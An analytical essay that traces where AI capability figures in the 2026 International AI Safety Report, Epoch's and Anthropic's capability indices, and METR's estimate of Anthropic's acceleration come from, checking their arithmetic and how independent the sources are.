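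The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* then reported the lag as Mozilla's claim. Its headline also presented a comparison of open and closed models as one of Chinese and US models. The article added no measurement, but a reader who had also seen Epoch's estimate and Mozilla's report might count three sources for the four-month figure.

A joint publication can also make one finding look like two independent ones, even when the testing is new. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed well below the latest leading models on cyber tests. That finding comes from one joint evaluation by two government institutes. Their separate tests of GLM-5.2 provide more independent evidence, even though the institutes did not publish those results jointly.

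## Where the International AI Safety Report gets its capability trends

The *International AI Safety Report* synthesizes existing research and does not test models. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) relies on METR and Epoch AI for nearly all its trends in general AI capability. Although more than 100 experts contributed to the Report, its statements about these trends are therefore not strong independent confirmation of what METR and Epoch have measured.

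### Who produces the Report

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, chairs it and leads a writing team of over 30 people. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to the internationally nominated advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to change.

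AISI and Mila, the Quebec AI institute, serve jointly as the secretariat. The 2026 edition lists nine people from AISI and five from Mila. The Second Key Update, published between the two full editions as *International AI Safety Report* (2025), names the same two organisations. AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the British Crown owns the Report's copyright. In May 2024, AISI listed the interim edition among its own products, alongside its testing software Inspect. AISI has also described the project as an independent, international review that it launched.

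AISI's own measurements are almost absent from the 2026 edition, though it could have used this position to promote them. The only AISI chart in the edition's chapters on capabilities and risks compares two models on tasks related to self-replication and doesn't show change over time. Timing may explain this. The Report covers evidence published before December 2025, and *AI Security Institute* (2025), a UK government factsheet, dates AISI's first trends report to 18 December. The Report therefore lacks one of AISI's clearest results, that models now complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

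The Report's cyber chart is more useful as a check on AISI because it uses other people's results. The two could still overlap a little if AISI's tests include some of the same public hacking exercises.

### Ten outside suppliers, two general trends

The 2026 edition has six charts of AI capability over time and one series of pictures:

| What it shows | Who produced the results | What the Report did with them | Main caveat in the Report |
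| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores on maths, science and programming benchmarks, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | Passed them on | Models may have trained on the test questions |
| Length of tasks completed with 80% success, since 2019 | METR | Passed them on | Real work is messier and often needs a higher success rate |
| ECI scores of the best open and closed models | Epoch AI, partly from other bodies' tests | Passed them on | None about the uncertainty of the scores |
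| Scores on four cybersecurity benchmarks | Four research teams | Combined them in one chart | Most tests cover isolated skills, not whole attacks |
| Biology and chemistry scores compared with experts | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Combined them in one chart | Making a weapon also takes materials and practical work |
| Accuracy on short factual questions | A public leaderboard | Passed them on | Leading models still give confident wrong answers |
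| Four pictures made from one prompt, 2022–2025 | The Report's own team | Made them | No score, only a visual comparison |

Apart from the pictures, the results come from ten outside sources, most of which cover one narrow field. Only Epoch and METR supply trends that people use to judge AI progress in general. Epoch's two charts overlap because the ECI uses MATH and FrontierMath, two of the benchmarks in the first chart.

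Besides these two charts, Bengio and colleagues credit Epoch for charts of training compute, training costs and AI companies' revenue. The report's writing group includes Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher, and Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, who co-wrote the source for one of the four cyber benchmarks. People who supply data can help prevent misreadings of it, but they are not outside reviewers of it.

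The Report's forecasts also depend partly on METR and Epoch. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about future scores on Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark. They gave a 50% chance that models would reach 55% on its undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The OECD contributed four scenarios for AI in 2030. The scenario in which progress stalls cites METR's study for what AI can already do, and the one in which progress continues cites Epoch's data on computing power. Both the Institute and the OECD therefore started partly from METR's or Epoch's work, so they are not fully independent sources on AI progress.

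### One claim about half-hour tasks

METR's study of task length appears in five sections of the Report, worded differently each time:

| Section | Wording, in brief | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities by 2030 | AI completes 30-minute software tasks 80% of the time, and this length doubles every seven months | Little, though the uncertainty in human times is missing |
| Current capabilities | 50% success on tasks of just over two hours, 80% on tasks of 25 minutes | The growth rate is missing |
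| What general-purpose AI is | The complexity of tasks doubles every seven months | Length became complexity |
| Reliability | Failure rates rise on longer tasks | The numbers are missing |
| Loss of control | The time for which agents can operate on their own doubles every seven months | Human time became running time |

The list of key developments at the front of the Report says that AI agents can now "reliably complete" some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier, but it gives neither a success rate nor a source. "Reliably" here means an 80% success rate, which the section on capabilities by 2030 describes as probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions.

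The increase from 10 minutes to 30 is also less informative than it looks. At a doubling time of seven months, task length grows about 3.3-fold in a year, so a model at 30 minutes would follow one at about 9 minutes a year earlier. The comparison therefore restates METR's trend and adds no evidence for it. Fithian later found that, in this range, METR's tasks barely get harder for AI as they get longer. The word "complexity" is therefore questionable too, since tasks can take three times as long without being much harder.

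The wording about loss of control changes the meaning most. METR measures time horizons by how long tasks take people, so a two-hour horizon is not evidence that an agent can work alone for two hours.

Another number does not fit METR's curve. In a technical supplement, Bengio and colleagues put the 50% horizon at 2.5 hours and the 80% horizon at 20 to 30 minutes, then write that success falls below 25% at four hours. Taking 25 minutes for the 80% horizon, the slope of METR's curve would be

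$$b = \frac{\ln 4}{\log_2(150/25)} \approx 0.54$$

At four hours, the natural logarithm of the odds is then −0.54 × log₂(240/150), or −0.36, which gives a success rate of about 41%. The fitted curve does not fall to 25% until tasks take about ten hours. The Report's figure may come from raw results on a few long tasks, which can differ from the curve, but the Report does not explain this.

### What the projection to 2030 leaves out

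Bengio and colleagues extend METR's trend to tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, and state that this assumes the trend continues. They do not mention that the trend had recently been faster. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024, compared with about seven months for the whole period since 2019.

Starting from 30 minutes at the end of 2025, a doubling time of seven months gives tasks of about 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks, by the end of 2030. A doubling time of 143 days gives about 3,500 hours, or some 20 months of full-time work. The 143-day figure describes 50% horizons and the Report's projection uses 80% horizons, but METR considers the two trends very similar. The faster trend rested on fewer models, which was a reason to prefer the slower one, but readers needed both numbers to see how uncertain the projection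 was.

Both projections also go well beyond METR's data. METR noted in its February 2026 progress report that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took its contractors eight hours or less.

The Report's figures for current models were also out of date when it appeared. It put the 50% horizon at no more than 2.5 hours, but METR had by then measured 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on its old task suite and slightly more on the new one. A two-month delay between the last evidence and publication is short for a document with so many reviewers, but because horizons were doubling every four to seven months, it made the headline number too low by almost half.

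### How the finding reaches readers

Summaries of the Report can easily omit its sources. The heise online news article *AI Safety Report 2026* says that "the scientists report the greatest progress" in maths, programming, natural sciences and autonomous operation. That is a fair summary, but a reader could take it to mean that the scientists had tested the models themselves. Most of the numbers for autonomous operation come from METR.

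The Australian government's page about the report by Bengio and colleagues is more careful. It says the report "finds" that capabilities have continued to improve, but also explains that the report aims to synthesise scientific evidence. The page names Australia's member of the advisory panel, Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO. His role was to comment on a draft that already contained METR's and Epoch's results, but readers may see his involvement as a sign that Australian experts had reached the same conclusion separately.

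### Epoch's data by way of Stanford

Some data reaches the Report through Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of data about AI. The Report takes its chart of notable AI models by country from the 2025 Index, whose lead author, Nestor Maslej, is one of the Report's core writers. The Index took the models from Epoch, which counts a model as notable if it meets any one of several conditions, such as a record benchmark score, more than 1,000 citations, over a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million. Another of the conditions, historical significance, is a matter of judgment.

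The country shares in the Index and the Report therefore both come from Epoch's count, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The chart shows where developers build models, not how capable the models are, but benchmark scores in this kind of index also need to be traced to whoever ran the tests. The Index adds a measurement only where its own team tested the models.

This chart also shows that repetition can introduce new errors. Bengio and colleagues give the shares as 64.5% for the US, 24.2% for China and 12.3% for the rest of the world. These add up to 101%, and the extra 1% is more than rounding can explain. If the first two shares are right, the last should be 11.3%.

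The figures for computing power differ more widely. According to the summary of the section on capabilities by 2030, the compute used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, but the text of the same section puts the growth at roughly 3,000-fold. Fivefold annual growth would produce the first figure over three years and the second over five. The stated open-weight gap also varies, from "less than one year" in the text to "approximately one year" under the chart.

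These numbers take only a few minutes to check because the Report names its sources. For a chart of attacks that trick AI agents with hidden instructions, it credits both the original study and the Anthropic document that cited it. Without named sources, an outsider could have noticed the contradictions but not easily found out which number was right.

### What expert review can add

The Report is a synthesis, so it is reasonable that it contains no new measurements. Policymakers need the best available data in one place, and leaving out METR and Epoch would make the Report worse. The Report also presents the trends alongside evidence that points the other way. It devotes much of its discussion to what it calls the evaluation gap, the tendency of test results to overstate how useful AI is in practice, and it cites a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 19%. Neither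 METR's chart nor Epoch's index gives readers this context on its own.

The reviewers were well placed to find certain kinds of mistakes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed the draft and could have corrected misquoted results for their own models. Statisticians could have objected to a bad method, and governments and companies with conflicting interests could have objected to a slanted selection of evidence. Bengio and colleagues report a high degree of convergence on the core findings, including that capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated. This is good evidence that a varied group of experts considers the data credible, but it doesn't amount to 100 separate confirmations because they were all reading the same data.

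Review could not have caught the errors in FrontierMath. The Report describes the rise in scores from under 2% in 2024 to about 25% for GPT-5, and notes that over 60 mathematicians vetted the problems. Yet many problems in the first version had errors. The problems are unpublished, which keeps them out of training data but also prevents most reviewers from checking them. The human completion times behind METR's time horizons are also hard to check, because someone would have to time people on the tasks again.

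A rough calculation shows how much this limits the value of review. Suppose a published trend has a 20% chance of being seriously wrong. A careful reader of the study could spot half of these errors, but finding the other half would require repeating the tests. If reviewers catch half of the visible errors and reject those trends, the chance that a trend they accept is seriously wrong falls to about 16%. If they catch every visible error, it falls to about 11%.

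A new measurement with its own tasks and human times could do more than expert review. Suppose it had an 80% chance of agreeing with a sound trend and a 20% chance of agreeing with a flawed one. If it agreed, the chance of a serious error would fall from 20% to about 6%, even without expert review. These probabilities are invented, and reviewers can also improve a trend by adding caveats instead of rejecting it. But review would not reveal an error that appears only when someone reruns the tests.

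## Anthropic's version of Epoch's index in METR's assessment

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR calculated this from benchmark scores Anthropic supplied, using an index Anthropic had adapted from Epoch's. All three organisations have reported faster progress, but their reports are not independent evidence of it.

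### How Anthropic changed Epoch's index

Anthropic introduced its version of Epoch's index in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic wanted to know whether AI had begun to speed up its own development, because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic reasons that if capabilities are not growing faster overall, AI is probably not accelerating them. The index can therefore help rule out an acceleration caused by AI, but if progress does speed up, the index cannot show that AI is the cause.

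The Anthropic ECI (AECI) applies Epoch's method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Anthropic fits all the results together, so its internal scores and Epoch's scores for other companies' models are on the same difficulty scale.

Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. The internal benchmarks change the mix of abilities that the index measures. In addition, few models and tests appear in both halves of the data, so the link between the halves is weak. In the first chart, Anthropic mistakenly gave the score of 130 to the second model named Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the first. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* points out this mistake, which Anthropic corrected in the card for Claude Opus 4.7.

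These problems affect growth rates less than scores. If the weak link placed every Claude model 5 points too high, a comparison with GPT-5 would be wrong, but the growth rate of the Claude models' scores would not change. The mix-up over Claude 3.5 Sonnet at most shifted and stretched the whole scale, which leaves the ratio of two growth rates unchanged.

Epoch's data also matter less here than the figure of 300 models suggests, and Anthropic relies on Epoch mainly for the method. Anthropic calculates growth only from its own record-setting models. Epoch's scores for other companies' models help estimate how hard the public benchmarks are, but an error in one of Google's scores, for example, would hardly change the trend for Claude.

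### Measuring a change of pace

Anthropic measured acceleration by fitting one straight line to its earlier record-setting models and another to its later ones, then dividing the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

A single strong model can produce a range like this. Suppose a developer's models normally improve by 1 point a month. It then releases three models at two-month intervals. The first two gain the usual 2 points each, and the third gains 6. Measured from just before the third model, the recent pace is 3 points a month, or three times the old one. Starting one model earlier gives a ratio of 2, and starting two models earlier gives 1.7.

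Anthropic tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index using only the data available at each past release date, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend. It concluded that the trend had bent upwards but did not know whether the faster pace would last. Its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

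### Why METR's figure was higher

METR had access to data on several later models. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

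Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models put the ratio at about 1.7, and that adding unreleased models raised it to about 1.9. METR's figure is therefore higher than the card's but near the bottom of the range Anthropic gave in April.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the unreleased models also made a lasting change of pace, rather than a one-time jump at Mythos Preview, look more plausible. But some of them may add little independent evidence. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user notes that two unreleased models on METR's chart share dates with public ones and infers that they are versions of the same underlying models. Their scores differ from the public models' by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace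 of 29 points a year. The same user finds that the data also fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace.

Brinsa explains that METR's interval covers errors in the models' scores but not uncertainty from the choice of models. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed moves the estimate to anywhere from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

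This assumption matters most when models are close to perfect scores. With a slope of 0.1 in Epoch's formula, a rise from 50% to 55% on a benchmark counts as 2 points of capability, but a rise from 90% to 95% counts as 7.5. If the hardest tasks are more or less difficult than the curve implies, the formula will overestimate or underestimate how much the newest models have improved. Anthropic had already found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so later models' capability scores probably depend even more on this part of the curve. Any such error would come from the method Anthropic took from Epoch, and would also affect METR's assessment.

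The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have improved slowly before late 2025, which would make its later progress look like a larger change. The 1.4 figure also has a weakness, because it requires Anthropic's and other companies' models to be on the same scale. This depends on the weak link between the two halves of the data, although Anthropic may have strengthened that link since April.

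### What METR could check

METR tested Anthropic's statistical choices, reviewed its training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models, so it might not have noticed if Anthropic ran a benchmark incorrectly or if a model had seen the questions in training. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

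METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. This limits what readers can check. According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not publicly describe important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing most of it to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the redacted version.

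This is how the information passes from Epoch to METR:

| Step | Inherited | New | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch's index | Results from leaderboards and developers, and later METR's horizons | Epoch's own test runs | Most of it, since the scores and code are public |
| Anthropic's index | Epoch's method and most of the 300 models | Internal benchmarks and Claude's results on them | The method and the public scores |
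| METR's assessment | Anthropic's index and its scores for unreleased models | METR's analysis, interviews and judgment | The published scores and arguments, but not most of the key evidence |

The index METR worked with may also have included some of METR's own measurements. Epoch had added METR's time horizons to its index by September 2026, so Anthropic's version would include them if Anthropic updated its copy of Epoch's data after that. Their effect would be tiny among hundreds of benchmarks, unless METR's series had an unusually large weight.

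METR concluded overall that Anthropic's models are improving at "around twice" the old rate on well-specified tasks, and that neither 1.3 nor 3 times the old rate would be surprising. METR used the index to reach this conclusion, so it does not independently confirm the 1.9 figure, but it adds some information because the team also saw the redacted evidence. Brinsa mentions a ratio of 1.97, which METR calculated from a leading indicator in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. If that indicator is based on AECI, the ratio's closeness to 1.9 is not independent evidence either.

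Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, wrote publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is not independent confirmation, because he and METR had good access to the same evidence. The Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and the newsletter article by Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, brought METR's estimate to a wider audience but added no measurements. Lorica's article also gave the lower figure of 1.4.

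### A match between 10 and 12

Cotra describes another apparent confirmation, based on her calculation of how much AI would have to speed up Anthropic's researchers to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from training compute as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Research also needs compute for experiments. In a simple model where compute and labour matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or roughly four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which she says matches her estimate surprisingly well.

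The staff reports are new information, but they came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. The calculation is also uncertain, as Cotra says. In April, Anthropic had found a speed-up of about four times in a staff survey and estimated that doubling overall progress would take a speed-up roughly ten times as large, or about 40 times. By that estimate, a speed-up of 12 times would fall well short, so the match between 10 and 12 depends on Cotra's assumptions.

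### Checks from outside Anthropic

Outsiders cannot run Anthropic's internal benchmarks, but they can check whether public results show the same acceleration. After METR's assessment appeared, a commenter on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong page, pointed out that Epoch's ordinary index also shows Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubling in late 2025. The public data are sparse and noisy, and because Epoch uses the same basic method, the comparison does not test the S-shaped curve. It does make it less likely that the apparent acceleration came from the internal benchmarks.

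The comment also questions the cause. OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's later bend might be the result of the same change, a year late. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably played a large part at first. In April, Anthropic had interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains behind Mythos Preview to human research. METR also interviewed Anthropic's staff, so the two accounts of the early period share a source.

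Alexander Barry's forecasts offer a different kind of check. Barry is the statistician who fitted METR's horizons to scores read off Anthropic's chart. If AECI predicted METR's results for new models, that would be evidence that Anthropic's internal benchmarks and METR's tasks measure similar progress. He made these predictions before METR published its results:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
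| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |

METR had too few long tasks to test the 50% predictions. Its interval for an earlier version of Mythos Preview includes both predictions, although one is less than half as long as the other.

The predicted 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was 1.8 times as long as METR's result, but the two figures are for different versions of the model, which may explain the gap. A METR result for Opus 4.7 could help to settle this. If the method overestimates all new models by the same factor, METR should find an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours for Opus 4.7. A result near 2.6 hours would suggest that the difference between versions caused the gap.

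### Ties of people and money

Barry has worked on several of the measures that readers compare. In *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, he lists a METR study of how modelling assumptions affect time horizons and two projects with Epoch: the April 2026 comparison of four measures of acceleration, and the method for single-subject indices. He planned to join Epoch on 25 May 2026 to manage the ECI, and in October he used the cyber version of the ECI to estimate the open-weight lag.

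The organisations are also connected through funding and access. Google DeepMind, a competitor of Anthropic, helped fund the paper behind the ECI, whose method Anthropic now uses to measure its own progress. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but says that AI companies give it model access and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. It also lists a partnership with AISI. During the Anthropic assessment, one team member declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

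Ties like these can influence which questions researchers ask and which methods they consider normal. METR, Epoch and Anthropic all use an S-shaped curve to convert test results into capability. People who move between projects may carry over an assumption that someone from another field would have questioned, but they can also spread corrections. Barry, for example, is well placed to notice when a problem in METR's model also affects the ECI.

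The ties do not show that anyone biased a result. Barry publicly pointed out Anthropic's scaling mistake, and METR disclosed the job offer and the extent of the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but, unlike the company, thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

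METR's dependence on access deserves more attention than the free tokens. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also decides which non-public evidence readers may see, so the published evidence could be unrepresentative even if METR is impartial.
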